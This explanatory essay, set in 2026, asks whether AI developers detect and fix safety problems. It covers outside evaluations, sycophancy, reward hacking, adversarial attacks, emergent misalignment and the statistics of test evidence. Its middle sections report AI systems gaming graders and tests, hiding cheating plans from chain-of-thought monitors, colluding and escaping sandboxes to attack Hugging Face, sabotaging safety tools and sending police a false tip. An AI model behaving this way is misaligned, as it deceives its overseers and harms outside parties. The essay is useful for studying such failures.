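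METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The chair of a British parliamentary committee then wrote to the company about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the full report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

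METR was at least free to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Otherwise, readers could mistake a heavily edited report for a complete one and feel reassured when it didn't mention some danger.

OpenAI chose four outside groups and named them in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their own terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) collects details of the rest in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

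| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and must confirm anything learned only from staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Independent, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
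| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so readers can't infer whether those models are safe from a lack of public findings. But it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

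In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of this promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

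Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. The public may therefore learn of a problem months after experts do, as with the firmware flaw.

Money could also limit the evaluators' independence. Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the human body while working for a company that sold lead. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic has said that its evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, but acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund this work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years.

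### What developers call unsolved

AI developers openly say that they haven't solved some safety problems. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He also said that researchers have not fully solved adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to behave well even when someone is trying hard to make it misbehave.

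Lindsey describes the difficulty of monitoring a model's reasoning, a problem that may be getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already uses some of these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

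Lindsey also says that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. He sees a growing need to find the root causes of such behaviour, which suggests that developers often can't yet explain it.

Developers seem unlikely to have exaggerated the chain-of-thought findings to make their models sound powerful or to win support for regulation, because each company was reporting that its new model is harder to supervise than an old one. Their admissions are good evidence that these problems are unsolved and that competent people are studying them.

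If models' reasoning is becoming harder to read, a clean safety record is becoming weaker evidence that a model is safe, even if the same team spends just as long looking for problems.

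## Do AI developers find and fix safety problems as they appear?

A developer that admits a problem is unsolved may still solve it before it does serious harm. Rohin Shah has made one of the strongest cases that developers will. He set it out in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, when he was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. He now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment.

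Rohin Shah expects AI to become more capable gradually. If he is right, AI systems will fail in survivable ways before any system can cause a failur​e that people wouldn't survive, and researchers will study and correct the early failures. Developers have a strong motive to do this, because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. As Shah wrote in his newsletter, "nobody wants to build unaligned AI". He also thought developers had little to gain from racing, since a small lead over a rival isn't worth even a small extra chance of extinction.

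He applied the same reasoning to deception. He thought an AI system that caused extinction would almost certainly have used deception first, and that it would be very surprising if nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system trying to deceive people.

Shah guessed that humanity had about a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction even if people who worry about the long-term future did nothing more. He later explained, in comments on an online summary by Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, that the figure covers only the risk from AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes. He added that on another day he might have said 80 or 95 percent. The estimate also depends heavily on AI progressing gradually. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he thought the chance of disaster would be around 70 percent.

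Shah's example of researchers responding well was fairness. Somebody noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. This example is weaker than he needs, because it shows that researchers worked on the problem but not that they removed it.

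Shah gave a later version of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recorded on 4 December 2025. He still expected to see many of the problems in advance, but was more explicit about a gap in the argument. At some point AI systems may become strong enough to seize power, and safety methods developed before that point have to keep working after it. A system that knew where the point was might behave well until it had passed it.

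Shah also took little comfort from how well current models behave. His worry began with systems whose arguments people can't follow, and he didn't think such systems existed yet. So the history of present-day problems can't show whether developers will manage the most dangerous ones, but it can test the part of his argument about whether developers notice, respond to and fix problems. Shah said in 2019 that historical case studies could change his mind about this.

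### Real solutions or bandaids

In the newsletter, Shah wrote that his main disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was probably about how the machine learning community would handle problems. He expected it to solve them properly, whereas they expected "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale", meaning one that stops working as models become more capable. He didn't know why people's intuitions about this differed. One reader replied that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something seems to work.

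A fix that removes only the symptom of a problem can also remove the warning that the problem exists. If a county fills a crack in a bridge weld and paints over it, the next inspector is less likely to notice that anything is wrong. Gradual progress helps only if early failures stay visible long enough for people to learn from them.

Bergal raised a related objection in 2019, that researchers might mistake an attempt at deception for an ordinary error and then release a bigger model with the same fault. Shah thought people would notice and investigate if a system deliberately hid information, though he admitted he had no particular argument that they couldn't miss it. Bergal also asked whether competition would push companies to continue despite failures. Shah found this somewhat implausible, even if the United States and China both believed that the first to build AGI would win everything,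 because extinction would still be worse than losing.

Wiblin's objections in 2025 concerned how companies work. Shah had explained that Google has to produce a single version of its Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, safety and fluency in many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly upset some of the others. Wiblin asked whether this would make it hard to respond quickly to a new danger. Shah partly agreed, saying that developers can more easily change the filters around a model, but that filters won't solve everything. Because a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, he advised outsiders to treat companies as apathetic, although he thinks they do care.

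This candid description partly supports the pessimists. A filter doesn't change the model it surrounds, so if filters are the easiest thing to change, busy companies will tend to change them instead of fixing the model.

Wiblin also put to Shah a complaint from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that whenever a model gets close to what a company had called dangerous, the company seems to raise the standard so that it can always release the model. Shah replied that evaluators learn what to test for from more capable models, and the tests then become more rigorous. But he conceded that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is improving its tests or raising the standard to justify a release. He recommended outside auditors who can see the examples and how the company graded them.

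### Sycophancy

Researchers described sycophancy well before it caused a public failure. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that training AI on human approval might produce "sycophants", systems that do whatever earns approval. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, measured something similar in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models a short biography of an imaginary user, then a question on which people disagree. On questions about philosophy and about language research, the largest models chose the answer that matched the user's views more than 90 percent of the time.

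In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five commercial and open assistants often apologised for mistakes they hadn't made when a user questioned a correct answer. Claude 1.3 did so 98 percent of the time. The researchers also found evidence for the likely cause, which is that people who compared answers for training sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

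Two months earlier, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google had published a paper showing that extra training could reduce sycophancy, though not eliminate it. They trained models on invented conversations in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with whether the user believed it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

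OpenAI explained the failure in a post on 2 May. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. Automated test results looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it ran before release measured sycophancy, though researchers had known how to measure it for more than two years.

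Testers did report a problem, but the company gave more weight to its numbers. This fits Shah's comment to Wiblin that his own team has plenty of ideas but finds it harder to put them into practice.

Withdrawing the update only restored the previous version, which was also sycophantic at times. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, in a test designed to provoke sycophancy, 14.5 percent of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with less than 6 percent of GPT-5's. Many users disliked the change of model, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

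Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for a broader kind of sycophancy, including in advice about personal conflicts. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use a sycophantic model again. Both measurements date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But a developer that wants satisfied users still has a reason not to fix the problem completely.

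### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the designer wanted. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so could earn the reward by switching off its camera. Later that year OpenAI published a real case in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

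One proposed remedy was to let people judge the results, since they would notice a boat going in circles. OpenAI and DeepMind tried this in 2017. In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Despite this problem, human feedback became the standard way to train chatbots because it was useful in many other ways.

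The problem became common in products around 2025, when developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens whatever scores well. That February, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed a programmer's tests without solving the general problem. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks.

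Researchers at OpenAI also showed that a natural fix can make a safety problem worse. They had been catching cheating by reading a model's chain of thought, so they tried penalising the model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out.

Shah told Wiblin about a method from Google DeepMind that comes closer to a real solution. A model that has to write tests for a program and then write the program could cheat by making the tests too easy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces how the model wrote them, so it learns to write easy ones. In the new method, an overseer judges the tests only on whether they look like good tests, and judges the program separately. The model then gets no later reward for writing easy tests, even if the overseer would never have spotted the trick.

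A drawback of the method is that an overseer will also mark down a brilliant step they don't understand. It also helps only with cheating that takes several steps. Shah thought companies might plausibly use it, but said it wasn't totally clear how big a problem reward hacking was. Seven months later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks were a main cause of a break-in at another company.

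It is hard to tell whether developers have stopped a model from cheating altogether or only taught it when not to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to investigate this. The method tests whether a model acts on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the person or program that scores its answers.

The researchers made two copies of a model. They trained one on invented documents, such as papers and news articles, which implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leaders want the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the style, and calculated

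grader gap = (rate when the grader favours the style) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

For example, if the first copy used the style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both preferences would score about zero, and one that followed the preference of OpenAI's leaders would score below zero.

The team applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in a late version than in an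 early one.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measurement on a model that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. A second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed much less. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests that the method could also measure other traits that are hard to test because models recognise tests.

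These results are directly relevant to Shah's crux. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to check, training it against bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what graders check. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away for this reason. They tested unfinished versions, so the size of the effect in released models is uncertain.

As of 2026, AI developers were still mostly fixing reward hacks one at a time. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as adding that some "can still slip through", especially as its models and training tasks become more complex. When OpenAI reviewed one training run from 2026, it found that complex cheating had become more frequent during the run and that training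 had reinforced it.

### Altered images

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier, a program that names what is in a picture, give a wrong answer by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation. A classifier adds up a little evidence from every number in the image. Suppose there are n numbers, the classifier gives each one a weight of average size m, and an attacker changes each by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction helps most. In the simplest kind of classifier, the total shifts by

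ε × m × n

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to see may add up to a large shift in a model's output. By early 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had fooled a commercial image-recognition service over the internet without knowing how it worked inside.

Many researchers proposed defences. In November 2015 Papernot and colleagues reported that a method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of attacks from 95 percent to below 0.5 percent in one of their tests. In August 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley showed that stronger attacks still succeeded against it every time. The next year they defeated ten published methods for detecting altered images.

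In February 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. An attacker normally works out how the classifier's answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled that information, but altered images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker could find them by other means. The researchers completely defeated six of these defences and partly defeated the seventh before the conference took place. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more, most of which had come with tests meant to imitate a determined attacker.

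Competent scientists proposed these defences and published their methods, and reviewers approved many of the papers. The defences failed because most tests had used attacks that the defences were designed to stop. An outsider who counted published defences in 2018 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

One approach, adversarial training, has lasted. Developers attack the classifier throughout training and teach it the right answers to the altered images. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used this method to train a classifier that labelled about 46 percent of images correctly under strong attack, on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. By 2024 other teams had reached about 74 percent. This is progress, but an error rate of about one in four is still high for photographs that people recognise easily.

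The same pattern has appeared with language models, where the attacker alters text instead of pixels. In October 2025 researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The new attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. In 2026 Boaz Barak of OpenAI still counted robustness to such attacks as an unsolved problem.

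This history is the clearest evidence for the bandaid view, though Shah could fairly reply that no catastrophe forced companies to solve the problem. Few criminals needed invisible changes to photographs when cruder tricks worked. Still, many capable researchers tried to fix the problem for more than a decade, so lack of interest can't fully explain the failure.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers had some warning of the first three problems, but very little of the fourth, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They had given GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave seriously bad answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o never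 gave such answers to the same questions.

For comparison, the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class on security. The code was the same, but the model trained on these examples didn't start behaving badly in general, so the code's apparent purpose made the difference.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, with the real ones included. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The team itself had found the effect by accident while studying something else. Hardly anyone had thought to look for this danger, so the lack of earlier warnings was almost no evidence of safety.

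Explanations followed quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that the narrow training had strengthened patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to something like a villainous character. They could largely reverse the effect by training the model on a few hundred good examples. The same month, another group reproduced the effect in much smaller models, so researchers without large budgets could study it too.

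The effect can also arise in a more ordinary way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers told an experimental model about ways to cheat on coding tasks used in training Claude. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave more widely. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes how the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

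Anthropic tried two remedies that illustrate Shah's distinction. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in many coding tasks. This was a bandaid, but it would have looked like a cure to anyone who tested only chats. Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these particular tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent, probably because it no longer associated cheating with being bad. Anthropic said it had begun to use this method in training Claude.

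The remedy was in real use nine months after the unexpected discovery, which is impressively fast and the best evidence here for Shah's view. It is less clear whether the remedy will last. In a 2026 post about its searches for misbehaviour, Anthropic cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from differences between models. A model may show a lower rate of some failure partly because the searchers haven't found the version of the situation that triggers it.

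### What developers noticed in 2026, and when

Shah's argument requires developers to notice failures soon after they happen. Two incidents in 2026 provide dates for checking this.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had intended many of these agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI, an agent left a message for others on 12 May, during training. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage, and the security team opened an investigation. The people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. The team made repairs, and the tests resumed.

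The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it connected the agents to the break-in. Hugging Face had therefore reported the attack publicly four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team had seen the early signs.

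OpenAI then invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that agents had tried to hide their cheating from the program that they thought would score them. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had detected and handled the incident, so the dates of the early warnings come only from OpenAI, though the company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on.

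The other incident began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains. It sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and nobody investigated it. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

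Anthropic described this and several other unintended actions in a public report on 9 October, 83 days after the false tip. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. By taking this sensible precaution, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring hadn't been good enough.

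Neither case involved a product that customers were using. Shah had told Wiblin that misaligned models were more likely to cause trouble inside a company, where they have more permissions, and that tests before a public release do little about this. He was right about where trouble was more likely. He also expected people to notice a system hiding things, and METR's investigators did, but only after the agents had attacked another company.

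### How long each stage took

The table gives approximate dates for the four problems. A repair counts as lasting if it has held up against determined attempts to defeat it and still works on current models.

| Problem | First described | Found in a product | First promising remedy | Lasting repair by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2021 | October 2023 | August 2023 | No, though measured rates fell in 2025 |
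| Reward hacking | June 2016 | February 2025 | June 2017 | No, though OpenAI patches most of the hacks it finds |
| Altered images | December 2013 | Early 2016 | December 2014 | No, only partial protection |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | Not clearly | June 2025 | Too early to tell |

The date when people first found each problem in a product depends on what counts as an instance of it. Recommendation systems that optimized for clicks were arguably hacking their reward years before any chatbot did, which would make the date for reward hacking considerably earlier. The four problems are also well known partly because they have been hard to solve. The table can't show how often developers succeed, because it leaves out faults that they fixed in a week and never wrote about.

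The table supports Shah's claim that people see problems in advance. Researchers described three of the four problems two to nine years before anyone found them in a product, and they proposed a remedy within two years in every case. None of the four had caused a catastrophe by the end of 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in was the kind of serious but survivable failure that Shah expected to come first.

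This record counts against his expectation that developers would fix problems properly rather than apply bandaids. Reward hacking has gone without a lasting fix for more than ten years, and altered images for almost 13. Warnings also helped less than he might have hoped. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released a sycophantic model, 20 months after Google's researchers had published a partial remedy.

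A 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction may still be a reasonable estimate, since developers might try much harder to fix a problem that threatened their own lives. But a fix that takes ten years would come too late if AI improved very quickly. Shah expects AI to improve gradually relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, though he told Wiblin that progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI systems took over much of the research.

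He answers that the same AI systems could speed up safety research just as much. The quick work on emergent misalignment makes this plausible for problems that researchers can reproduce and study in small models. Faster research would help less with delays like OpenAI's in 2026, when one team saw the agents' messages in May but the people in charge of the response in July didn't understand what the messages meant.

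## Which signs distinguish a solved problem from an unexamined one?

The driver on the cracked bridge can't scan the weld, but she can ask the county who is responsible for it, when somebody last scanned it and what they found. People who can't do AI research can ask similar questions about a safety problem in AI. Seven signs are worth looking for.

| Sign | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
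| A precise statement of the problem | People could agree on whether the problem has gone | It may cover only the part that is easy to measure |
| A named owner | Somebody has to answer for a failure | The owner may lack money or authority, or may prefer to find nothing |
| Published tests, including failures | People have looked and will report bad news | Every researcher may use the same test, with the same gap |
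| Independent attempts to defeat the fix | The fix has survived people who wanted to break it | The attackers may have had little time, skill or access |
| A measured residual risk | How much danger remains | The figure holds only for the conditions of the test |
| Visible failures | A remaining fault would soon come to light | Some faults do harm for years before anyone notices |
| Tests repeated after conditions change | The evidence applies to today's system | Developers may have tuned the system to the old test |

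A solved problem should show nearly all of these signs. A problem that experts have examined but not solved usually has a precise statement and a long list of published failures. That list can look alarming because people are searching for failures and reporting what they find. An unexamined problem may have no recorded failures, so when someone points to a clean record, it helps to ask which tests produced it.

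Independent attempts to defeat the fix are probably the best single sign, as the encryption competitions showed. One good test score is much weaker evidence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how twelve models ranked on four published safety tests for agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running programs. The rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural because the tests covered three different kinds of risk, but a company could truthfully publish only the score from the test on which its model did best.

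### Reputation, confidence and a lack of complaints

People more often rely on weaker signs, such as a developer's good reputation. Suppose a team's last ten products all met a demanding safety standard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate how much this should reassure a customer who knows nothing else about the team. If each product is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, the expected chance that the next one succeeds after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next product falls short. The risk may be higher still, because the next product is rarely exactly like the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone exchanges reportedly met a target of at most three minutes' downtime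 a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

General confidence that "people here know about that" is an even weaker sign that a problem has been solved. After its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for a while, so they could have truthfully said they knew about it. But none of the company's tests before release measured it.

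A lack of complaints is useful evidence only if the people affected can tell that something is wrong. Shopkeepers noticed at once when the year-2000 bug stopped their card machines. Patients couldn't feel that an oximeter was misreading their oxygen level, and many chatbot users enjoyed being flattered, so they may not have seen it as a fault.

### Estimating the flaws that two teams missed

Suppose two teams separately search the same program for flaws. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, so together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58.

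The overlap gives an estimate of how many flaws they missed. The team with 30 found 12 of the 40 flaws on the other team's list, or 30 percent. If it is equally good at finding flaws that aren't on that list, then its 30 flaws are 30 percent of the total. The program therefore has about 100 flaws, of which 42 remain unfound. In general, the estimated total is

(number found by team A × number found by team B) / number found by both

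Biologists use this method to count the fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of the next catch has marks.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 9 shared flaws instead of 12, the total would be about 133, and with 15 it would be 80. A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes a flaw found by one team is no easier than average for the other to find. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar assumption about programs that several teams write separately so that one version can compensate for another's faults. In experiments, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

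Some flaws can also be hard for every team to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the program really has 200 flaws, 40 easy to find and 160 hard. One team finds 60 percent of the easy flaws and 10 percent of the hard ones, or 24 + 16 = 40. The other finds 45 percent of the easy flaws and 7.5 percent of the hard ones, or 18 + 12 = 30. On average, the two teams will have about 11 easy flaws and one hard flaw in common. They would report 40, 30 and 12 shared flaws, as before, and again estimate a total of 100, but 142 flaws would remain unfound instead of 42.

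If both teams miss the same kind of flaw, those flaws don't affect any of the three numbers, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. But it can be too high if the teams divided the program between them, because then they had little chance to find the same flaws.

### What a clean test record rules out

When testers find no failures at all, the number of trials determines how reassuring the result is. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, called the 95 percent upper bound. For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to

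3/n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which may be far too high for a widely used product. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them asked one question a week of the kind tested, a 1 percent failure rate would mean five million bad answers a week.

The bound is valid only if the trials are independent. If a tester asks each of 30 questions in ten slightly different wordings, and the wording makes no difference, she has effectively run 30 trials and can rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent.

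The trials must also be representative of real use, which is hard to arrange when the model can recognise a test. Anthropic reported that, judging by its internal activity, Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour. But if a model behaves differently when it notices a test, even a million clean trials may be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

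Testing also becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. A common requirement for the computers in passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive. By the 3/n rule, confirming that a computer meets it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

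Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and watches it run without failure for some period, should give it even odds of running that long again without failure. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justifies even odds for the next thousand, but is very little evidence about the next billion.

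Finding and removing faults doesn't overcome this limit. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers had to run the program nearly twelve times as long to improve its reliability less than fourfold, because they had already removed the faults that showed up most often. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so trials that ran without failure before the repair are weaker evidence that the program is reliable after it.

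Testers cannot exclude a very rare disaster just by running the system and seeing nothing go wrong. Someone who claims the chance is one in a billion must be relying on something else, usually an argument about how the system works.

### When safety rests on an argument

If a report concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance if its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the argument may contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake can be far greater than one in a billion. The full probability is

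P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million. That is almost all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

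The chance of a flaw is plausibly at least one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may be more careful, but they have also made mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. The fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

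Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at very high energies. Some people feared it might make a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the main study of this danger, later spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far greater.

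The study itself had three layers of argument:

1. Several physical theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If black holes didn't evaporate, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge. Cosmic rays, which hit the Earth at higher energies than the collider can reach, would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside the planet, and the Earth is still here.
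3. If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Three arguments are much better than one, because a disaster requires all three to fail. If each had an independent one in a hundred chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But they are probably not fully independent, since the same physicists made all three and relied on some of the same physics.

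Ord and colleagues thought the remaining risk still needed more study. The world then had about 6.5 billion people. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives in return for the collider's discoveries, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good basis for assuming it was that low.

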